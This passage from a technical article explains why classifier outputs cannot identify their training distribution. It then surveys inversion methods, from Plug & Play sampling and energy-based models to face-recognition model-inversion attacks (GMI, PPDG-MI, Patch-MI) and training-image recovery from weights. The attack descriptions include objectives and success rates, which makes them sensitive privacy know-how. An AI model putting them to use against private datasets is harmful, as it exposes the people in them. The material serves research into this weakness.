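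Knowing the size of each class doesn't help much either. ImageNet's class sizes are public, and a class's share must equal the average of $p(y\mid x)$ over the collection. This gives one equation per class, but there are far more possible pictures than classes. In the example, changing the indoor-dog collection's shares to 5%, 40.5%, 45% and 9.5% makes 50.5% of its pictures "Labradors", the same share as in the outdoor-dog collection, but only about 28% of those Labradors are on grass. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available information determines it uniquely, and the share of Labradors on grass is not identifiable from the outputs.

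A classifier's weights can contain more information about its training images than its outputs do. In *Generator Born from Classifier*, Yu and Wang (2023) agree that predictive models lack information about $p(x)$, but argue that large networks implicitly retain some of it in their weights because they memorise training samples.

### Highest score, random draw or fixed output

Maximising a class score means changing a picture until no small change raises the score further. Different starting pictures may lead to different results, but how often each appears depends on the starting pictures and the step size. Counting the results therefore gives no information about the training distribution.

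Sampling from $p(x\mid y)$ means drawing each kind of picture as often as it occurs in the class. In a faithful sample of the indoor-dog collection's "Labradors", about one picture in six would show an empty lawn. Such a picture would look like a failed reconstruction, and a method that discards everything below 90% confidence would remove it.

PreImageGAN instead targets $P(X\mid f(X)=y)$, the distribution over images to which the classifier assigns one exact list of probabilities $y$. In the example, a request for 99% Labrador returns only dogs on grass, and a request for 90% returns only dogs without grass, whichever collection the classifier was trained on. Combining these draws into a sample of "Labradors" requires knowing how often each output occurs among the Labrador-labelled training images, but those frequencies are the column of the table that the reconstruction was supposed to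 recover.

A classifier's outputs don't determine the relative frequencies of images within a single preimage. If yellow and black Labradors on grass both get exactly 0.99, their proportions in the sample have to come from $p(x)$. An attacker who doesn't have the training images can only take these proportions from an auxiliary dataset, which may contain far more yellow dogs than the training set.

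### Steering with two separate terms

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned the product in Bayes' rule into a sampling procedure. (Nguyen had also led the earlier study of fooling images.) The procedure starts from some picture and repeatedly applies

$$x\leftarrow x+\epsilon_1\,\nabla_x\log p(x)+\epsilon_2\,\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)+\epsilon_3\,n$$

where $c$ is the chosen class, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the picture, and $n$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a standard bell curve. The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the picture more plausible as a picture of anything. The $\epsilon_2$ term raises the classifier's confidence in the class, and the last term adds random noise so that the procedure keeps moving between different pictures. With small steps, equal values of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and a matching amount of noise, the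 pictures approximate random draws from $p(x\mid y)$.

Older methods are special cases. Setting the three values to $(0,1,0)$ removes both the prior and the noise, which gives the method used to make fooling images. A penalty on large pixel values, like the one Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used, is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on a blank image, still without noise.

To get a better prior, Nguyen and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input. The difference between its output and its input, divided by the variance of the noise, approximates the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which makes computing $p(x)$ itself unnecessary. This method modelled the data poorly when applied to pixels, and it moved too slowly from one picture to the next. Later versions searched over the 4,096 numbers in one of AlexNet's last layers, and a generator trained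 on ImageNet converted these numbers into a picture.

The version that produced the best pictures used $\epsilon_1=10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2=1$ and $\epsilon_3=10^{-17}$. The explicit prior term had a tiny multiplier and there was almost no noise, so the procedure was closer to maximisation than the formula suggests. It still produced varied, often nearly photographic images, partly because the generator, which has learned to produce realistic pictures from almost any list of numbers, itself acts as a prior. But nothing ensures that different kinds of image appear in the right proportions.

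Maximising a class's activation can produce images that resemble only an unusual subset of its training images. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, an earlier method with a similar generator but no learned prior over the 4,096 numbers kept producing a close-up of a single plant against a green background. These pictures closely resembled the nine training images with the highest cardoon activation, but randomly chosen training images of cardoons were much more diverse.

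Nguyen and colleagues also kept the ImageNet generator and replaced the classifier with one trained on 205 kinds of scene from the MIT Places dataset. The method then produced alleys and hotel rooms, although the generator had never been trained on those classes. These pictures combine $p(y\mid x)$ learned from Places with $p(x)$ learned from ImageNet, so they can be recognisable hotel rooms without having the furniture, lighting or camera angles that were usual in the Places photographs.

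### Reading a density into the class scores

The argument so far assumes that a classifier supplies only $p(y\mid x)$. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, challenge this assumption. Softmax uses only the differences between class scores and discards their overall level. They propose to use the level as well, by defining

$$p(x,y)=\frac{\exp(S_y(x))}{Z}, \qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))}{Z}$$

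where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the ordinary softmax. In physics-inspired language, $-\log\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))$ is the energy of the picture, and pictures with low energy are probable. Computing $Z$ would require summing over all possible pictures, but it cancels when one compares two pictures. If this $p(x)$ matched the training distribution, VGG16 would supply both factors in Bayes' rule and the limit would disappear.

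Ordinary training doesn't make it match. Take any function $c(x)$ of the picture and add it to every class score. The softmax becomes

$$\frac{\exp(S_y(x)+c(x))}{\sum_k\exp(S_k(x)+c(x))}=\frac{e^{c(x)}\exp(S_y(x))}{e^{c(x)}\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))}=\frac{\exp(S_y(x))}{\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))}$$

so every probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. But the implied $p(x)$ is now proportional to $e^{c(x)}\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))$. In the earlier three-class example, raising the scores from 5, 3 and 1 to 7, 5 and 3 changes none of the probabilities, but the sum of exponentials rises from 171 to 1,265, which makes the picture look about seven times as common.

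The choice of $c(x)$ is completely free. For any distribution $q(x)$ that gives every picture some probability, choosing

$$c(x)=\log q(x)-\log\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))$$

makes the implied distribution exactly $q(x)$. The same classifier can therefore imply that its training images were mostly Labradors on grass, or mostly television static. If its developers release only the probabilities, an outsider who uses their logarithms as scores gets a sum of exponentials of one for every picture, which makes static and photographs equally common. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge this freedom and describe their method as making use of it.

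Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied such a shift to VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They added ten times the sum of the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer to every class score. All output probabilities stayed the same. Heat maps that Grad-CAM computed from the scores moved to the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the shift, because the loss has zero gradient with respect to it. The experiment concerned heat maps, but the same shift would also make pictures with strong activations in that corner look far more common.

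The freedom matters for reconstruction as well, since the definition of softmax implies

$$S_y(x)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log\sum_k\exp(S_k(x))$$

Gradient ascent on a raw score therefore raises the class probability and the implied $p(x)$ together. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had good practical reasons to maximise scores instead of probabilities, but their images also depend on the implied $p(x)$, which training does not determine. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this dependence by using the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ and supplying the prior separately.

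Some evidence suggests that the scores of real networks are less arbitrary than the algebra permits. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) start from the same shift and ask why input gradients often highlight sensible parts of a picture when they could be almost anything. They conjecture that ordinary training unintentionally brings the implied distribution of each class closer to the real one. To test whether this match affects the gradients, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added term that encourages the match. The gradients became more structured and explanatory, while making the match worse had the opposite effect. The added term lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%.

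This makes the conjecture plausible, but it doesn't show how close the match is in an ordinary classifier. Sensible gradients could also have other causes. Even if the match is often good, someone who has only the scores can't tell whether it is good for the classifier at hand.

### Training the implied distribution

Joint training removes the freedom to add $c(x)$ to the scores by maximising $\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$ over the training images. Adding $c(x)$ changes the second term, so the scores' overall level affects the loss. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) works out the ideal case, in which the model is sufficiently flexible and a generator is trained alongside it. The energy then equals $-\log p(x)$ plus a constant, which shifts all images equally and so doesn't affect their relative probabilities.

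Grathwohl and colleagues called their jointly trained classifier JEM, for joint energy-based model. Each training update raises the implied $p(x)$ of real photographs and lowers it for pictures to which the model currently assigns high probability. The computer finds these pictures by taking 20 noisy gradient steps, starting from earlier results or sometimes from pure noise. Training was unstable and regularly had to be restarted.

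The main tests of JEM used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of a similar design. When noise images were adjusted until each classifier gave "car" a probability above 90%, the ordinary classifier's images still looked like unstructured noise, whereas JEM's showed visible features of cars. But JEM's $p(x)$ was still rough. It was higher for a CIFAR-10 photograph than for a photograph of a house number only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

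Adversarial training alters each training image slightly to increase the loss, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. This makes the network less sensitive to meaningless changes, so gradient ascent tends to produce more recognisable pictures. But the usual loss depends only on the output probabilities, so adding $c(x)$ changes neither the loss nor the altered images. Adversarial training by itself therefore does not determine $p(x)$ either, even if the pictures look realistic.

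Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, combined adversarial training with JEM. They first compared the energies of real, adversarially altered and generated pictures on CIFAR-10. The average energy difference between a real picture and its altered version was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for a JEM and 1.46 after adversarial training. JEMs, however, gave generated pictures energies much closer to those of real ones. The combined method lowered the difference between real and altered pictures to 0.89. It also correctly classified 68.76% of CIFAR-10 images under a standard set of attacks, 10.78 percentage points more than the best method using adversarial training alone. Its generated pictures were about as good as those of other JEMs.

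Similar energies don't guarantee similar distributions, though. A model could produce only yellow Labradors on grass, all with realistic energies, and omit most of the class. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes JEM's images as worse than those of dedicated generative models and its repeated sampling as a bottleneck. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions train more stably and with less computation, but most keep the sampling loop, and some replace it with a trained generator.

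Joint training can also change how the network classifies. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven JEMs with the same architecture, varying only the balance between the two terms. They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, one of which tests whether a network relies on the parts of an object that people consider informative. On every benchmark, the network that matched people most closely was trained on a mixture of the two terms. A jointly trained network may therefore rely on different features from an ordinary one, so a tree in its reconstructions would be poor evidence about the ordinary classifier.

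Joint training also requires photographs. VGG16's developers could have used it before releasing the network, but anyone without the original images would have to use others, and the resulting $p(x)$ would describe those images instead.

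## Where do other methods get the information that the classifier lacks?

Someone who has only an ordinary trained classifier must get $p(x)$, or a substitute for it, from elsewhere, and the choice of substitute affects what the reconstructions show. In the dog-and-grass example, suppose the developers trained their classifier on the indoor-dog collection and an outsider uses the outdoor-dog collection as an auxiliary dataset. About 90% of the outsider's reconstructed Labradors will include grass, instead of 26%, and the extra grass comes entirely from the auxiliary dataset.

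### Averages left inside the network

Many networks newer than VGG16 contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer computes the mean and variance of each feature map over a batch of images, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to keep the values in a convenient range. The finished network may have to classify a single image, with no batch to average over, so the layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances. These averages remain in the published file and describe the training images.

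Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, turned the averages into a prior. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels of a batch of images $\hat x$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\hat x,y)+\mathcal R_{\text{prior}}(\hat x)+\alpha\sum_l\Bigl(\lVert\mu_l(\hat x)-m_l\rVert+\lVert\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-v_l\rVert\Bigr)$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the images their intended labels. The second penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In the sum, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the feature maps in layer $l$ for the synthetic batch, and $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the stored averages. Without the sum, the method is DeepDream, an older technique for making images that score highly for a chosen class.

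Using the stored averages made the reconstructed images much easier for other classifiers to recognise. Yin and colleagues reconstructed 224×224 images from ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, and tested them on four other ImageNet classifiers. Those classifiers recognised the intended class in 80.1% to 94.4% of the images, compared with 6.7% to 28.0% for DeepDream. The images' recognisability therefore doesn't depend only on quirks of ResNet-50, although all five networks learned from the same photographs.

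In another test, Yin and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on 140,000 synthetic images, using the original network's outputs as labels. The new network classified 73.8% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, only 3.5 percentage points less than the original. The synthetic images must contain most of what a network needs to tell the classes apart, but they could do so without showing how common each kind of picture was in the original training data.

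The averages are too few to describe the training distribution in detail. ResNet-50 stores 53,120 of them, about a third as many numbers as in a 224×224 colour picture. They record only how strongly each filter responded on average and how much its response varied, across all 1,000 classes and all positions in the picture, so they don't show whether grass appeared behind dogs or cows. If filters for green texture often responded during training, a synthetic batch needs green texture somewhere to match them, and it can easily go in the space around an animal. DeepInversion can therefore add greenery that the class score did not require.

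The published images have plausible surroundings, such as clouds around a balloon, water around a catamaran and forest below a volcano. But Yin and colleagues note that most backgrounds are simplified, with plain green for grass and plain blue for the ocean, while bears' heads keep their detail. They suggest that the network may have retained only the details that help with classification. Alternatively, the images may look alike because the search always starts from the same kind of noise. The plain green would be informative about the classifier only under the first explanation.

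An extended version of the method adds variety by favouring images that the original network classifies correctly but a network still in training does not. With this change, pictures of handheld computers began to include hands. ImageNet photographs of handheld computers presumably often show hands too, but the number of hands in the synthetic pictures depends on what the network in training has already learned, so it can't be used to estimate how often hands appear in the ImageNet photographs.

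None of this works directly on the original VGG16. Batch normalisation appeared in 2015, a year after VGG16, so the network has no such layers and its file contains no running averages. Yin and colleagues tested VGG-16-BN, a version with batch normalisation. Its weights were trained separately, so reconstructions from it are at best indirect evidence about the network that Chaplygin and Chacksfield examined.

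Anyone who has some of the training images can compute the missing averages by running those images through the network. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a network trained on synthetic images made with averages from 100 original images reached 83.64% accuracy, compared with 84.44% when the stored averages were used. Getting training images would be easy for VGG16, since ImageNet photographs are available, but not for a lock whose developers kept every photograph private.

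### Other people's faces

An attacker who wants to reconstruct the faces a face recogniser was trained on can use photographs of other people. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Secret Revealer* with an attack called generative model inversion (GMI). The attacker needs the classifier's weights and a set of public faces, which can be unlabelled and don't need to include anyone the classifier recognises.

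The attack begins by training a Wasserstein GAN on the public faces. An additional term rewards the generator for making

$$\mathbb E_{z_1,z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1))-F(G(z_2))\rVert}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert}\right]$$

large, where $F$ gives the attacked classifier's internal features for a picture, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two lists of random numbers. Without this term, different lists might produce faces that the classifier can hardly distinguish, and the search that follows would have little to work with.

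The attacker then fixes the generator and searches for the list $z$ that minimises

$$-D(G(z))-\lambda\log C(G(z))$$

where $C$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen person and $\lambda$ is 100. The discriminator's score $D$ keeps the picture realistic. Searching over $z$ instead of over pixels also restricts the result to pictures that the generator can draw. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and kept the result with the highest probability for the chosen person.

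For their main experiment, they trained classifiers on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and used photographs of other people from the same collection as the public faces. They cropped the pictures to 64×64 pixels, which removed most of the background. They checked the reconstructions with a different face recogniser that was 96% accurate on the 1,000 people. When the attacked classifier was based on VGG16, this recogniser identified the right person in 28% of the reconstructions and had the right person among its top five guesses in 53%. Optimising the pixels directly, with no prior from public faces, scored 0%, even though the attacked classifier gave those pictures the intended labels.

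Another of their experiments helps separate the prior's contribution from the classifier's. The attacker had a photograph of the target with the centre of the face hidden. A generator that filled the gap using only the visible parts of the photograph and general knowledge learned from public faces produced an identifiable picture 34% of the time. When the search also used the VGG16-based classifier, this rose to 78%, so the classifier accounted for most of the additional successes. Chaplygin and Chacksfield could have made a similar comparison by training their generator without the class term and checking whether its images still contained anything tree-like.

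### How much the classifier can correct

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, classifiers that predict better are also easier to invert. A simplified version of the argument shows how much depends on the prior. Let $q(x)$ be the distribution of the generator's pictures. Bayes' rule combines it with the classifier to give $q(x\mid y)$, the attacker's estimate of the class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far an estimate is from the true distribution, and is zero when they match. For this estimate it is

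$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x\mid y)\,\Vert\,q(x\mid y)\bigr)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x\mid y)\,\Vert\,q(x)\bigr)-\mathbb E_{p(x\mid y)}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)}\right]$$

where $q(y)$ is the average probability that the classifier gives the class over the generator's pictures. The first term on the right is the error of the prior on its own. The second is the correction from the classifier, which is large when the classifier gives real members of the class a much higher probability than it gives the generator's average picture.

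In the dog-and-grass example, the outdoor-dog collection starts at a divergence of 2.05 (using natural logarithms) from the true indoor-dog "Labradors". The classifier reduces this by 0.33, to 1.72. About five-sixths of the error remains because a classifier can correct a prior only where its outputs differ. Most of the error concerns whether the dogs are on grass, and the classifier gives similar probabilities to dogs on grass (0.99) and other dogs (0.9).

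### A zero that came out as a six

In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues found a case in which the prior visibly determined the result. They trained a classifier on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only images of the digits 5 to 9. When they used GMI to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6. The attacked classifier labelled the image a 0 because it had no class for 6 and the round shape was closer to a 0 than to a 1, 2, 3 or 4. A classifier trained on all ten digits did not label it a 0. An observer who didn't know what the training digits looked like might have wrongly concluded that the zeros had tails.

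Chen and colleagues changed both stages of the attack. In the first, they ran the attacked classifier on every public picture and recorded its probabilities for the private classes. A public face might get 40% for one private person and 10% for another. They trained the discriminator to predict these probabilities as well as to tell real pictures from generated ones, which encouraged the generator to retain the features that distinguish the private classes. Another term favoured generated pictures that the classifier labelled confidently. With these changes, the attack could generate a "0" even when the public pictures showed only the digits 5 to 9.

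The second stage fits a bell curve over lists $z$ instead of finding the single best one. For each class, the attack adjusts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, draws $z=\sigma\epsilon+\mu$ with random numbers $\epsilon$, and minimises the average loss over these draws. On CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels, a separate face recogniser identified the right person in 72% of reconstructions from a VGG16-based classifier. GMI reached 21% in the same comparison, a little below the figure in its original paper. Changing only the second stage raised GMI's success to 47%, and adding the classifier's probabilities to the discriminator's task raised it to 62%. The preference for confident labels accounted for the remaining rise to 72%.

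The reconstructed faces of each person vary in pose, expression and hair, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as a recovered distribution. But the loss is an average over individual pictures, so it is lowest when the single best picture is drawn every time, which favours shrinking $\sigma$ towards zero. How much variety remains depends partly on the starting value, $\sigma=1$, and on stopping after 1,500 steps. Counting the beards in the output therefore would not show how many of the training photographs had one.

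### Retraining the generator on its own results

In *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, Peng, Han and colleagues used a statistical test to confirm that public and private face images differ even when both show celebrities. They found that attacks became steadily less successful as the difference grew. To address this, their method, PPDG-MI, adapts the generator during the attack instead of leaving it fixed.

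It works in a loop. The attacker runs an ordinary attack, applies random changes such as crops to the reconstructions, and keeps those that the classifier still labels with the highest average confidence. The attacker then adjusts the generator so that it draws pictures like these more often, and repeats the attack. For small images, this means further GAN training on the public faces together with the selected reconstructions. For larger images this could damage a good generator, so the attacker makes a more local change. Given a selected reconstruction $\hat x$, the attacker first finds a similar picture that the generator already draws easily:

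$$z_p=\arg\min_z\;\mathrm{LPIPS}\bigl(\hat x,G(z)\bigr)-\lambda_1 D\bigl(G(z)\bigr)$$

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using a neural network's features instead of raw pixels. The attacker treats a high discriminator score $D$ as a sign that the generator often produces such pictures. The attacker then keeps $z_p$ fixed and changes the generator's weights slightly to bring $G(z_p)$ closer to $\hat x$. The most successful version does this for groups of pictures at once.

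Peng and colleagues tested the method on 224×224 faces, with a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality portraits. For a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CelebA, one round of retraining raised the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier identified correctly from 80.80% to 88.53%, and more rounds raised it further.

The attacker's new training pictures all come from the old generator, and the attacker uses the classifier's confidence to choose which ones to keep. The loop can therefore reduce only errors that affect the confidence. If the public portraits have blurred backgrounds and the classifier ignores backgrounds, each round will reinforce the blur, even if the private photographs have sharp backgrounds. A "6" that the classifier confidently labels "0" could also be kept and become more common.

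Peng and colleagues illustrate their method with points on a plane instead of images. After retraining, all the reconstructed points moved to the centre of the target class. Peng and colleagues count this as a success because the centre shows the class's most representative features. For faces, a reconstruction from the centre shows a typical face but does not show how varied the training images were.

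### Strokes borrowed from another alphabet

The face attacks need public images of the same kind as the private ones. *Patch-MI* weakens this requirement by assuming only that small patches look alike in the two datasets. If $x_i$ is a patch and $x_{-i}$ is the ring of pixels around it, the assumption is

$$p_{\text{private}}(x_i\mid x_{-i})\approx p_{\text{public}}(x_i\mid x_{-i})$$

A stroke that enters a patch from the left should continue in much the same ways whether it belongs to a Korean character or a Latin letter. The derivation also treats the probability of a whole picture as the product of these patch probabilities. This is an approximation, because overlapping patches count the same pixels several times.

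The discriminator computes a score $D_i$ for each patch and adds the scores up, and the generator and discriminator compete over

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x}\Bigl[\log s\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i D_i(x)\bigr)\Bigr]+\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\log\Bigl(1-s\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i D_i(G(z))\bigr)\Bigr)-\lambda\log p(y\mid G(z))\Bigr]$$

where $x$ is a public image and $s$ converts the total into a probability. The last term is the familiar reward for getting the intended label. The handwriting experiments used 32×32 pictures and 8×8 patches placed four pixels apart, which makes 49 patches per picture. The classifier also had to recognise each picture after small random rotations and crops, which makes it harder for the generator to rely on a fragile pattern of pixels.

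The method attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, using 520 kinds of Korean character as the public images. A separate digit classifier gave 99.72% of the resulting pictures their intended labels, but the pictures' precision was only 0.0028. Precision here is the share of generated pictures that fall close to real ones, as measured by a neural network's features. A picture can thus be easy to read as a "4" without resembling the fours in the training set. Part of the difference may come from pen and style, which the patches copied from the Korean characters.

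A patch prior supplies the look of small details but leaves their arrangement largely open. A conventional GAN trained on the digits themselves produced digits, but the patch-based generator, trained on the same digits with no class term, also produced symbols that do not occur in the dataset. In an attack, the arrangement must therefore come mostly from the classifier.

The discriminator in the 2018 experiment also scored patches, which makes it more plausible that VGG16 was responsible for the tree-like arrangement. Even if the bark and leaves had the texture of fabric, that might not be evidence about VGG16.

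*Patch-MI* still requires the attacker to know roughly what sort of images the classifier handles, such as greyscale handwriting or colour photographs, and it has been demonstrated only on small images. A colour experiment at 32×32 pixels attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and took its public images from CIFAR-100, with closely related classes removed. Both datasets contain ordinary colour photographs, so this was a less demanding test of dissimilar images than the one with Korean characters and digits.

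### Reconstruction without any images

Some methods use only the classifier and general assumptions. *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) trains a generator without a discriminator or auxiliary images. The generator is trained mainly to produce pictures that the classifier gives the intended labels. That objective alone leads to mode collapse, because one successful picture per class is enough to meet it.

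To get more variety, they encode the label in a random vector. For ten classes, they draw ten random numbers and apply softmax, and the position of the largest entry determines the class. A vector might assign 35% to "3" and divide the rest among the other digits. The generator's loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this vector and the classifier's output, so the generator must learn to make pictures that produce many different outputs. They supply the label again partway through the generator, as a 10×10 grid with ones in the row and column of the intended class. Another loss term penalises pictures in a batch whose internal features are too similar.

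Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, add a term that pushes the features of different pictures to be orthogonal, with no direction in common. They tested the method on small classifiers of digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, all at most 32×32 pixels. More than 95% of the generated pictures got the intended label, but they were "unlike anything the model was trained on". Increasing the weight on dissimilar features produced more distinct clusters within each class. The amount of variety therefore depended on the chosen weight and gave no information about variety in the training images.

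Suhail and Sethi (2024) try to get closer to the training images in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* by using three ways a classifier may respond differently to them. The classifier should be more confident about training images, its output should change less when their pixels change slightly, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights should be smaller, since training has already reduced the loss on these images. Suhail and Sethi also add a smoothness term and a penalty for pixel values outside the valid range, so even this method uses a modest prior about what images look like.

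These signs are less specific than they seem. Confidence did not distinguish AlexNet's fooling images from photographs. The gradient condition partly repeats the confidence condition, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a class score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log P_y)}{\partial S_k}=P_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the intended class and 0 for the others. When the intended class has a probability of 99.99%, none of these derivatives is larger than 0.0001 in size. The gradient for each weight is a sum of these values multiplied by the effect of the weight on each score, so confidently classified static will usually have a small gradient too. Stability under small changes adds more, since many fooling images lose their label when the pixels shift slightly. But a generator that can optimise for stability may also find stable patterns that look like nothing in the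 training set.

Yu and Wang's *Generator Born from Classifier* makes more specific use of the weights by training a generator to produce images that together satisfy mathematical conditions linking a network's final weights to its training images. The information comes from the training process instead of a general rule about confident classifiers. How much information these conditions provide depends on the theory behind them, which researchers have also used to recover individual training images.

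### Choosing the distribution or the classifier in advance

An examiner who can specify $p(x)$ does not need to guess it. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) starts from a known source of images, such as a program that renders scenes of simple objects, or a generative model trained on the relevant data. It then samples images from this source, conditional on the classifier's confidence being close to a chosen value. The examiner can request images for which the classifier gives two classes equal probability, or images that it misclassifies with high confidence.

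*Bayes-TrEx* shows how the classifier behaves on images from a source the examiner chooses. If the source were pictures of dogs in gardens, the method could find pictures that VGG16 classifies as a Labrador with 99% confidence, but they would all contain gardens because the examiner chose that source. The method is therefore well suited to finding errors but unsuited to discovering what an unknown training set looked like.

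Developers can also change the classifier so that it in effect carries part of the prior itself. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images by gradient ascent on adversarially trained networks, whose input gradients tend to follow the shapes of objects.

However, they drew the starting points from a bell curve fitted to real images of the class, rather than from plain noise. If most Labradors in the collection stood on lawns, the starting picture would tend to be green near the bottom, and the finished picture might keep that colour whether or not the classifier relied on it. The approach also requires a robust classifier, so it can't be used to examine an ordinary VGG16 without retraining it.

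The table compares the methods for which the source of the prior is easiest to isolate. The versions described here all need the classifier's weights because they use its gradients.

| Method | Source of the prior | Needed besides the weights | What the prior can add to a picture | Largest images shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional generator (Chaplygin and Chacksfield) | Clothing photographs | About 2,800 auxiliary images | Garment outlines, folds, fabric texture | 1024×1024 |
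| DeepInversion (Yin and colleagues) | Stored batch-normalisation averages | Batch-normalisation layers in the network | Colours and textures common across all classes | 224×224 |
| GMI (Zhang and colleagues) | Public images of the same kind | Unlabelled public images | Whole shapes from public classes, such as a "6" for a "0" | 64×64 |
| Distributional inversion (Chen and colleagues) | Public images with the classifier's probabilities | Unlabelled public images | Poses, lighting and hair usual in the public images | 64×64 |
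| PPDG-MI (Peng and colleagues) | Public images and earlier reconstructions | A generator for similar images | The same, reinforced by each round | 224×224 |
| *Patch-MI* | Patches of public images | Public images in the same medium | Stroke thickness, edges and local texture | 32×32 |
| Network inversion (Suhail and colleagues) | Assumptions about variety in the output | No images | Artificial differences between pictures of one class | 32×32 |

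## Can the actual training images be recovered from the weights?

Part of the training set can be recovered from the weights of some small networks. Haim and colleagues obtained recognisable copies of dozens of training photographs from a classifier's weights, without auxiliary images or a generator. The Bayes argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only a classifier's outputs. The attack relies on a theorem about the weights that training eventually produces. Yu and Wang's generator uses the same theorem.

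### Where training leaves the weights

A network can separate two classes with a single output $\Phi(\theta;x)$, where $\theta$ is all its weights and $x$ is the image. A positive output means the class labeled $y=1$, and a negative output means the class labeled $y=-1$, so the product $y\,\Phi(\theta;x)$ is positive whenever the network is right. The margin is the smallest value of this product over the training images. The images with this value are "on the margin", and the network classifies them least decisively.

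Once the network classifies every training image correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that these proportions approach a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training image } i$$

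The goal of this problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training image a product of at least 1. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, but smaller weights may exist elsewhere.

The proof assumes the standard two-class loss and infinitely small training steps. At some point during training, the loss must be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training image correctly. The network must also be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network without biases makes the output eight times as large. ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

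At a stationary point, the weights satisfy

$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and $\lambda_i\ge 0$ is the multiplier of image $i$, which is zero for every image not on the margin. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from the margin images alone.

For example, a classifier with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$ might be trained on the points 1 and 3 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. The constraints are $w\ge1$, $3w\ge1$ and $2w\ge1$, so the smallest permitted weight is 1. Only the point 1 is on the margin, with a multiplier of 1. The other points could move to 50 and −70 without changing the weight, so nobody can recover them from it.

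### Searching for images that explain the weights

An attacker knows $\theta$ but not the images or the multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with random candidate images and multipliers and adjust them to minimise

$$\alpha_1\Bigl\lVert\theta-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)\Bigr\rVert^2+\alpha_2\sum_{i=1}^m\max(-\lambda_i,0)+\alpha_3L_{\text{prior}}$$

The first term measures how poorly the candidates explain the weights, and the second penalises negative multipliers. The prior only penalises pixel values outside −1 to 1. The attacker doesn't know the number $n$ of training images, so the number of candidates $m$ should be at least twice any plausible $n$, with half in each class. Surplus candidates do no harm, since they can have a multiplier of zero or duplicate another candidate.

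The approach is plausible because each weight gives one equation, and there can be more weights than unknown pixel values. For 32×32 colour photographs, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 4.1 million weights, while 500 such photographs contain about 1.5 million pixel values. But nonlinear equations can have more than one solution even when they outnumber the unknowns, and Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain why their search found real training images.

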